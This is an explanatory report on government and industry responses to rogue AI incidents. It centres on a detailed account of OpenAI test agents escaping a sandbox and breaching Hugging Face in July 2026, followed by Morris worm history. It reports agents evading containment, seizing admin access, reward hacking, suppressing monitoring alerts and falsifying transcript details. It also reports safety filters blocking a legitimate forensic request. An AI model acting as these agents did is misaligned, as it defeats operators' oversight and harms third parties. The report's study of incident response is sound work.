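# Government and Industry Responses to a Rogue AI Incident

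## What a rogue AI incident is and what responders can do

In a rogue AI incident, an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that its operators have not authorised. It might break into another company's computers, spend money, or copy itself onto machines that its operators do not control. Once somebody notices, engineers look for the system and try to stop it, while companies and officials decide whom to tell and what to keep secret. In a severe case, a government may want to order the model shut down, or to cut a building's network or power.

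Most research on dangerous AI concerns prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found very little work on what to do after a system has begun to operate outside human control, and the most relevant work had appeared within the previous year. The question became a practical one in July 2026, when AI agents at the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic had suggested making kill switches mandatory, Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* for Scientific American. A kill switch is a maintained ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model, or a legal power to order this. Members of Congress had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep such an ability, but the bill was still in committee.

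### Definitions

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the most exact definition of a rogue AI incident. It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", but the definition does not require an agent to be more intelligent than a person. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the plainer term "rogue AI".

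"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies count an agent's actions as instructed if it obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page (a prompt injection) or responds to a secret trigger that a saboteur trained into the model (a backdoor). They therefore do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The operator's policies can be implicit, so an agent that breaks an unwritten rule may still cause an incident.

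A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer has probably found a near-miss if they discover that a supposedly sealed test environment had an open route to the internet that the agent happened not to use.

Control incidents overlap with cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its data, while a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system. The July break-in was both. An agent that makes payments nobody approved, or moves machinery it isn't authorized to move, causes a control incident even if it doesn't break into any computer system.

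"Loss of control" is an older and looser term. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, defines it as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This does not quite match the US definition. If an agent breaks a rule and a monitor halts it a second later, a control incident has occurred, but oversight worked. A society could also come to rely on AI decisions so heavily that nobody can effectively overrule them, even if no agent ever breaks a rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive loss of control. Emergency response can do little about it because there is no moment when it is discovered.

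Writers also disagree about how serious an incident must be before the term applies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies it to everything from a chatbot that slips past a guardrail to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, give the example of an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. That would count under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues would exclude it because they reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The deletion does seem to be an SI control incident.

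Stix and colleagues deal with the disagreement by grading events on severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. The line is rough, as they found only 12 scenarios in 130 works concrete enough to price. Emergency response applies only to the first two grades, because strict loss of control can't be reversed.

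The choice of definition affects when people warn others about an incident. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

A rogue AI incident differs from misuse and ordinary system failure. A fraudster who directs an agent to empty bank accounts is misusing it, and a chatbot that crashes or returns nonsense has failed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) argues that the distinction matters to responders because in cases of misuse or failure the authorities can order the system's owner to act. A rogue agent may have an owner too, but the owner may be unable to stop it. In the first hours nobody may know which kind of event is under way, because responders start from symptoms and the symptoms can look the same. That is a good argument for the broader category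 in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### Agents, weights and copies

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Without tools, a model can only produce output for somebody to read. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it write and run code, use websites, send messages or pass work to other agents. It can carry out long tasks by itself, using whatever accounts and machines it can reach.

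Many copies of a model can run from the same weights at once, on one machine or on thousands, and stopping one copy leaves the others running. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those files afterwards. Even when a developer keeps its weights closed, an agent might not need to copy them elsewhere to persist, because it could keep sending requests to the model through an unmonitored account. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to look for both the copying of weights and the unmonitored running of a model.

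Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the places where a rogue system could run are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the places where it could have been trained.

A responder first needs to know where the agent is running. If it runs on its developer's own machines, stopping it can be very easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall.

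Responding is harder when the agent runs on leased machines. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's closed weights, trains them further for its own product, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many firms' computers. The developer has no operational control over the agent or the hardware. The data centre can switch off the machines, but has no particular reason to know what they are running. The firm could act, but the agent is feeding it falsified logs, so it sees no sign of a problem.

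The worst case is a set of copies on computers that nobody has identified. Colgan and colleagues largely set this case aside because they think pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network would work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and a sophisticated system may have spread to consumer devices. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. Nobody would have to find the rogue system first, but the scheme would affect only chips built that way, so copies on older or household machines would keep running.

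### The response ladder

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible measures in six steps, from the most precise to the least precise and costliest. In the table, a "deployer" is a firm that puts a model to use, whether or not it made the model.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or no one is watching closely enough |
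| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; revoking of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or access keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
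| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operators | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Monitoring does not stop an agent by itself, but every later step depends on it. The credentials in step 2 are the passwords, keys and tokens that a computer uses to prove it is allowed to access another. Revoking them can shut an agent out of other people's systems while it is still running. This is containment, which means keeping the agent from reaching further computers, accounts or people, whether or not anyone has shut it down. Revocation works only as well as the list of credentials is complete, and an agent that creates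 new accounts for itself makes the list incomplete. Both steps have shown weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

From step 3 onward, the response also harms people uninvolved in the incident. Shutting down a model cuts off all its users, and shutting down a shared building also disables the other tenants' computers. In step 5, the authorities must compel the companies that carry traffic between networks, and the exchanges where those networks meet, to block every path to the site. Step 6 requires the least knowledge of the software but does the least to protect others on the same supply.

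Still, a measure's place on the ladder is only a rough guide to the harm it could do, because its breadth matters at least as much as its kind. Gruetzemacher sorts measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect no more than a single facility, class 1 measures restrict networks or computing clusters more widely, and class 2 measures shut down power or other critical infrastructure on a scale that could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people. Cutting one data centre off the grid is the top step on Colgan and colleagues' ladder, but it would fall in Gruetzemacher's class 0. Disconnecting a whole region's networks, one step lower on the ladder, could do far more damage.

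A ladder also suits some incidents better than others. When many AI systems have set one another off by accident, as trading programs do in a stock market crash, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that trip at once and reset quickly. He reserves the ladder for a system that works against its responders. He would then keep each measure in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because restoring the network too early would undo the response.

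The six steps give responders fewer than six independent chances to stop a capable system. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the steps below the grid could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A system that can persuade, deceive or coerce the people in charge could cause all four failures at once, so multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly understate the risk that they all occur. The lower steps may well be enough for less capable systems. Vermeer judged in September 2026 that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

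### Three questions and ten cases

A response depends on who knows about the incident, who has the power to act, and who bears the losses that acting causes. Low on the response ladder, a single company may see the logs, control the machines and lose the revenue. It can act quickly, but this leaves the decision to the party that would lose the most by stopping. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch would be trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned." Higher up, the people with the power to act have not seen the logs, and much of the loss falls on uninvolved people. Even among companies, it is unclear who is responsible for what. In November 2026, NIST still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as something to clarify.

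There is little direct evidence on any of this, and laboratory work does not fill the gap. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results they could be confident would fully carry over to real use. Of the ten cases most relevant to response, only the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real rogue AI incident. The incident-reporting rules and a government order that made a company withdraw a model are also real, but they concern duties and powers and did not involve a rogue agent.

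Four cases are older analogues: the campaigns against the Morris worm and Conficker, two programs that spread themselves across the internet; the secrecy around atomic data and, later, software flaws; the internet shutdowns in Egypt and Iran; and the warnings that other countries did or did not receive after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The last three cases deal with events that have not happened: the Brown University study of cutting electricity to a data centre, Vermeer's preliminary RAND study of three ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and a simulated White House meeting about an attack by rogue agents.

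## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left a closed test environment at OpenAI to reach the internet. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. The agents had instructions to hack, but KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that nobody had told them to break into another company's servers.

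Two models took part. A research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public but which was running here with reduced safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

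The known harm was small for a break-in of that size. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem connected to the test. The agents also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

OpenAI could easily switch off the research model without anybody's permission because it had the weights and controlled the machines. It was harder to identify the source of the breach. By OpenAI's account, nine days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face's systems and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably behind it.

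### Warning signs from late May

Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had set up on a shared software server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI disclosed this in an August 26 technical report.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

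The server failed late on July 4, overloaded by agent activity. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control. This time they quickly took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they knew about and reported one to JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On July 8 the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw and had a new message board.

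The repair lasted about a day because it changed the server but not the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed, and training had rewarded some of this conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a flaw to copy the answer to its task and was rewarded for completing it.

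OpenAI also failed to share information internally. The responders of June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI concedes that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Those leaders therefore saw the problem as a compromised server, a familiar security problem with a known fix.

The decision of June 27 looks like OpenAI's best missed opportunity. It came a day after agents obtained administrator access to the server and two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI probably already had a control incident, as US agencies defined the term in October. In fairness to the on-call staff, a network scan during a hacking test is easy to mistake for the test itself. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

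### How the two companies found the connection

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they were able to run commands there. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's technical report.

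An AI-assisted system for sorting alerts eventually linked the signals, and Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access. The last agent action the company could reconstruct was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13. Staff then fixed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

Hugging Face could contain the attack by shutting the agents out of its own systems, but it could not stop the agents themselves, because they were running on someone else's computers and it did not know whose. Its defence may not be the only reason the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, for reasons they could not establish.

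On July 16 Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and said that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. The incident looked like a crime to Hugging Face, which did not know which model had powered the agents. Its disclosure referred to an attacker throughout and considered whether somebody had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model.

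OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and at first saw no link with Hugging Face.

They found the link on July 20. The files that the agents had stored in an outside account included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own clean-up. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. Hugging Face had also found the outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21.

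| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff notice the message board and internet access (about May 26) | First breach of Hugging Face's production systems (July 11) | About 46 days |
| On-call staff advise against stopping the test (June 27) | First breach (July 11) | 14 days |
| First breach (July 11, 04:38 UTC) | Last recorded agent action (July 13, 14:14 UTC) | 57 hours 36 minutes |
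| Last recorded agent action (July 13) | Hugging Face's public disclosure (July 16) | 3 days |
| Last recorded agent action (July 13, 14:14 UTC) | OpenAI's internal alert (July 19, 12:03 UTC) | 5 days 22 hours |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure (July 16) | The companies find the link (July 20) | 4 days |
| First breach (July 11) | The companies find the link (July 20) | 9 days |
| The companies find the link (July 20) | OpenAI's public admission (July 21) | 1 day |

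The date when OpenAI realised its agent was the source is disputed. Two people told Reuters it was July 16, the day Hugging Face published its post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If so, OpenAI took five days to go public. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The request to cancel credentials that no longer worked fits the later date better, although that account also comes from OpenAI.

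The discovery was partly luck. The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Without that alert, the connection might not have emerged until Hugging Face followed up the server name in its evidence. OpenAI's July 21 statement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate about the alert, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which it had not.

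OpenAI's three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face, and this timing made it harder to respond. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Switching off the model

OpenAI's responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. The shutdown then went as follows:

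- July 19: responders stopped the runs in progress and began disabling the evaluation across the research environment.
- July 20, first hours: they terminated six groups of software processes that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on the shared server) that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves.
- July 20, later: they blocked ExploitGym from launching at all. They cut outbound network access for the whole research environment and later removed the shared server from it.
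- By July 23: staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, and they locked the weights.
- July 25: OpenAI ended all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the research model and for models derived from it.
- July 29: staff found one more checkpoint from the same family, a saved version of the weights that was still in light use, and shut it down.

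OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere.

OpenAI could begin stopping a particular test within hours, but it took four days to report that the model family was shut down and ten to find the last known checkpoint in use. These delays occurred under close to the best conditions a developer could hope for. The research prototype had no paying customers, OpenAI reported no effect on its products, and it could switch off the prototype without a court order or another company's help. Michael Vermeer's remark that one can "literally unplug a cable" applies only if the developer knows everywhere the model is running.

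The dates of the shutdown are not fully consistent. If all work involving the model family had stopped by July 23, it is unclear what OpenAI still had to stop on July 25. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype, but its staff found the extra checkpoint a day later. The statement may have been true of the prototype, since the checkpoint belonged to a wider family. Still, a government that had ordered OpenAI to shut the model down might have accepted confirmation on July 23 or July 28 and wrongly considered the matter closed.

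OpenAI may have taken some of this time deliberately. After it cut the network on July 20, the remaining copies posed less danger, and investigators had reason to preserve evidence. The case therefore doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could have acted. But no list of every running copy existed when responders needed one.

Switching off one model would not have been enough. The agents that regained administrator access to the shared server on July 19 ran on a different internal model, and they found and used keys and code left over from the earlier break-in. OpenAI therefore also rebuilt the compromised machines, and for the same reason responders have to remove what a rogue agent leaves behind as well as the agent itself.

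OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on it had also got into Hugging Face's systems. The company reasoned that the version on sale has safeguards that the tested version lacked, and in August it still described GPT-5.6 as commercially available. The decision may well have been right. But because OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 available to paying customers, the incident provides no evidence of how quickly it would switch off a model that earns it money.

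OpenAI has since committed to responding much faster. It aims for its monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically when nobody responds. If the rule on urgent alerts had been in force on June 27, and the alert had counted as urgent, the test would presumably have stopped.

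OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, however, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026). The 30-minute rule depends on those alerts, so it would not help if agents suppressed them.

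### Why commercial models refused to help Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to read a record of more than 17,000 agent actions, much of it scrambled. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to decode the material, reconstruct the sequence of events and list which credentials the agents had touched.

They first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. According to noze's summary, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safety filters blocked them. Such filters can have difficulty distinguishing someone asking what attack code does from someone who wants to use it.

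Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so no outside company could block the work. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside Hugging Face, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the commercial ones had handled the requests. With the model's help, the company did in hours what it estimates would usually take days.

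The logs were misleading as well as long. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents had left behind monologues and test code that responders couldn't tell apart from real intrusion tools. The responders therefore rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies. Lee now recommends rebuilding over trying to reconstruct an attack path that the agents may have partly made up.

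Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident happens, but it did not conclude that developers should drop their filters. A developer could instead give known security teams special access, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the break-in. Lee is sceptical of relying on such exceptions: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The timing supports his view, because the refusals came during the response and OpenAI's offer came after containment. But a company without powerful computers may have little choice, and access arranged in advance would be more useful to it than a model it cannot run.

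Policy on open weights involves an awkward trade-off. Published weights are permanent, which is a problem if a model goes rogue, but that permanence also made GLM-5.2 dependable for Hugging Face's responders.

Congress noticed the refusals. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote in a letter about the incident that they wanted to understand the limitations of security guardrails and how to make test environments safer.

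### The METR and Redwood investigation

Pressure on OpenAI to explain the incident grew quickly. On July 25, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 and published its full report on August 26, 36 days after its first admission.

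OpenAI also gave access to three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

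OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to events between June 26 and July 13. This excluded the signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published text, and they paraphrased others.

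An obvious criticism of these terms is that OpenAI, the company under examination, decided what the examiners could see and publish. Fortune (2026) drew attention to the narrow range of dates. Wijk and colleagues partly answer the criticism. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and that it invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

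The investigators are unusually frank about the pressure they faced. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that these considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues' findings about the agents seem fairly secure because they rest on a large number of records that OpenAI did not select sentence by sentence. The investigators even departed from OpenAI's July announcement that the models were after the test's solutions, concluding instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. However, agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. There was also so much material that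 the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

The restrictions matter more for judging how well OpenAI responded. METR and Redwood did not examine how the company detected the problem or shut down the model. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers. The account of events from the July 19 alert to the last checkpoint on July 29 therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

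### Federal agencies, the states and California's lawsuit

According to Reuters, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure does not describe any action that followed, and OpenAI's July 21 statement does not mention a federal investigation. According to both companies, their own staff and private firms did the containment work. The clearest federal response came in October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA issued general voluntary practices. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the incident as an example.

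Schneier on Security asked in August why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The post also said that the break-in would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A reader replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the company's conduct looked more like recklessness. That is a real obstacle when nobody instructed the agents to break in.

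State governments acted sooner and targeted OpenAI directly. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general demanded an explanation from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also told it to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, including those about the use of other accounts and services, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena for information.

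On November 16, California sued OpenAI, 118 days after the company's admission. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and to give up any profits from those practices.

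Bonta's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment with known weaknesses, and then ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. The events of May 26, June 27 and July 5 support much of this, but they do not establish whether OpenAI understood the signs at the time. Its own account suggests that the people in charge of incident response did not.

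Bonta also contends that the incident was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because losing control can mean many things. Bonta alleges that later discoveries included attacks on informational websites and on foreign government databases holding health information, which would make at least some of the cases far from trivial.

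OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument may help OpenAI less if the labs identified the challenge before the incident, because a danger the industry already knew about would be easier to foresee. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information with it. In his complaint, Bonta describes the same dealings as stonewalling and says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

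## How industry and government fought the Morris worm and Conficker

OpenAI could shut down its own research model, but no single company could shut down an AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers with different owners. The closest past cases are computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network without anybody's help. A virus, strictly speaking, needs a person to carry it, for instance by sharing an infected disk. Many documents from 1988 call the Morris worm a virus, but Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* explains why it was a worm.

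A worm poses much the same problem for responders as a self-copying AI would. Nobody has a list of the infected machines, and another infected machine can reinfect a cleaned one.

A rogue AI differs from these worms in two ways. First, a worm can't devise new methods. The Morris worm had a fixed set of ways into a computer, whereas OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within days of the company closing the old one. Second, a worm needs far less computing power. Conficker ran unnoticed in the background of ordinary office computers, while a leading AI model needs powerful chips and a file of weights that can be hundreds of gigabytes in size. Far fewer machines could run the model, and their owners would be more likely to notice. An agent might get around part of this limit by spreading small worm-like programs across ordinary computers while the model itself ran in a few data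 centres.

### The Morris worm, November 1988

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly used for research. No organisation was responsible for managing the whole network, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The Morris worm, written by a Cornell University graduate student, began to spread on the evening of November 2.

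It infected two makes of computer running versions of the Unix operating system, and it had four ways in:

- a testing feature in the mail program sendmail that let an outsider run commands
- a programming error in finger, a service for looking up a computer's users
- guessed passwords
- lists of "trusted" computers that could connect without a password.

The Morris worm did not destroy files or reveal private data. People noticed it because its author made a mistake: the program was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy, but the check often failed, so copies piled up and slowed the machine. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly better version could have gone undetected for weeks.

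Nobody had an emergency plan or knew whom to call. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes people phoning and e-mailing colleagues they already knew and trusted. It concludes that this "old boy network" worked. On Thursday evening Eugene Spafford of Purdue University started a mailing list, which many of these people joined. Teams at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, captured copies of the worm and worked backwards from the machine code to a readable version. MIT finished at about 5 a.m. on Friday, some 36 hours after the worm's release.

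Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix at 5:58 a.m. on Thursday, about 13 hours after the worm's release, without waiting for that analysis. The fix closed the hole in sendmail. Bostic also advised managers to rename the compiler and linker, which the worm used to build itself on each new computer. Renaming them protected a computer even if the worm found a way in that nobody had yet discovered.

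The worm could also get in through a flaw in finger. According to the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, someone at Berkeley discovered the flaw at around 8 a.m. on Thursday and e-mailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. MIT noticed the same attack at about 6 p.m., and Bostic posted a fix at 10:18 p.m., about 14 hours after the first discovery.

The MIT and Berkeley teams published how the Morris worm worked but held back their reconstructed code. They reasoned that anyone could add a destructive line or two to the code and release it again, while writing a new worm from a description would take much more skill.

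### Cutting the links

Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves. GAO judged this effective in the short run but found that it also delayed news of the fixes. Some sites shut off their mail, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. These sites stopped receiving warnings but remained exposed, because the worm had other ways in. They also delayed messages they would normally have passed on to others.

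At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, a Harvard researcher posted an anonymous warning with three steps to stop the worm, but it reached MIT, a few miles away, too late to help. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at about 26 hours, but the time stamps they reprint show a delay of about 50 hours, with the message arriving on Saturday morning.

At 11:30 a.m. on Thursday the Defense Communications Agency also closed the gateways between Milnet, the military's unclassified network, and Arpanet, the main research network. It reopened them at 11 a.m. on Friday. The closure may have slowed the worm's spread, but it came too late to keep the worm out of Milnet. The worm had entered an Army laboratory's computer on that network nearly 12 hours earlier, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The agency's monitoring had not helped, because the worm's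 traffic looked like routine activity.

The Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory received its first fix on Thursday evening, about 12 hours after Berkeley posted it. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on staff and was getting conflicting reports through non-technical people. Lawrence Livermore, another Department of Energy laboratory, disconnected early on Thursday, but its team stayed in touch with Berkeley by phone and heard directly about the work on a fix. Disconnecting seems to have done much less harm to a site that had another way to get expert advice. Participants at the post-mortem meeting therefore proposed a bank of phone lines that would play recorded news of the network's status and fixes.

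Reconnecting was slow too. GAO reports that some sites were still off the internet almost a month later.

### How many computers the worm infected

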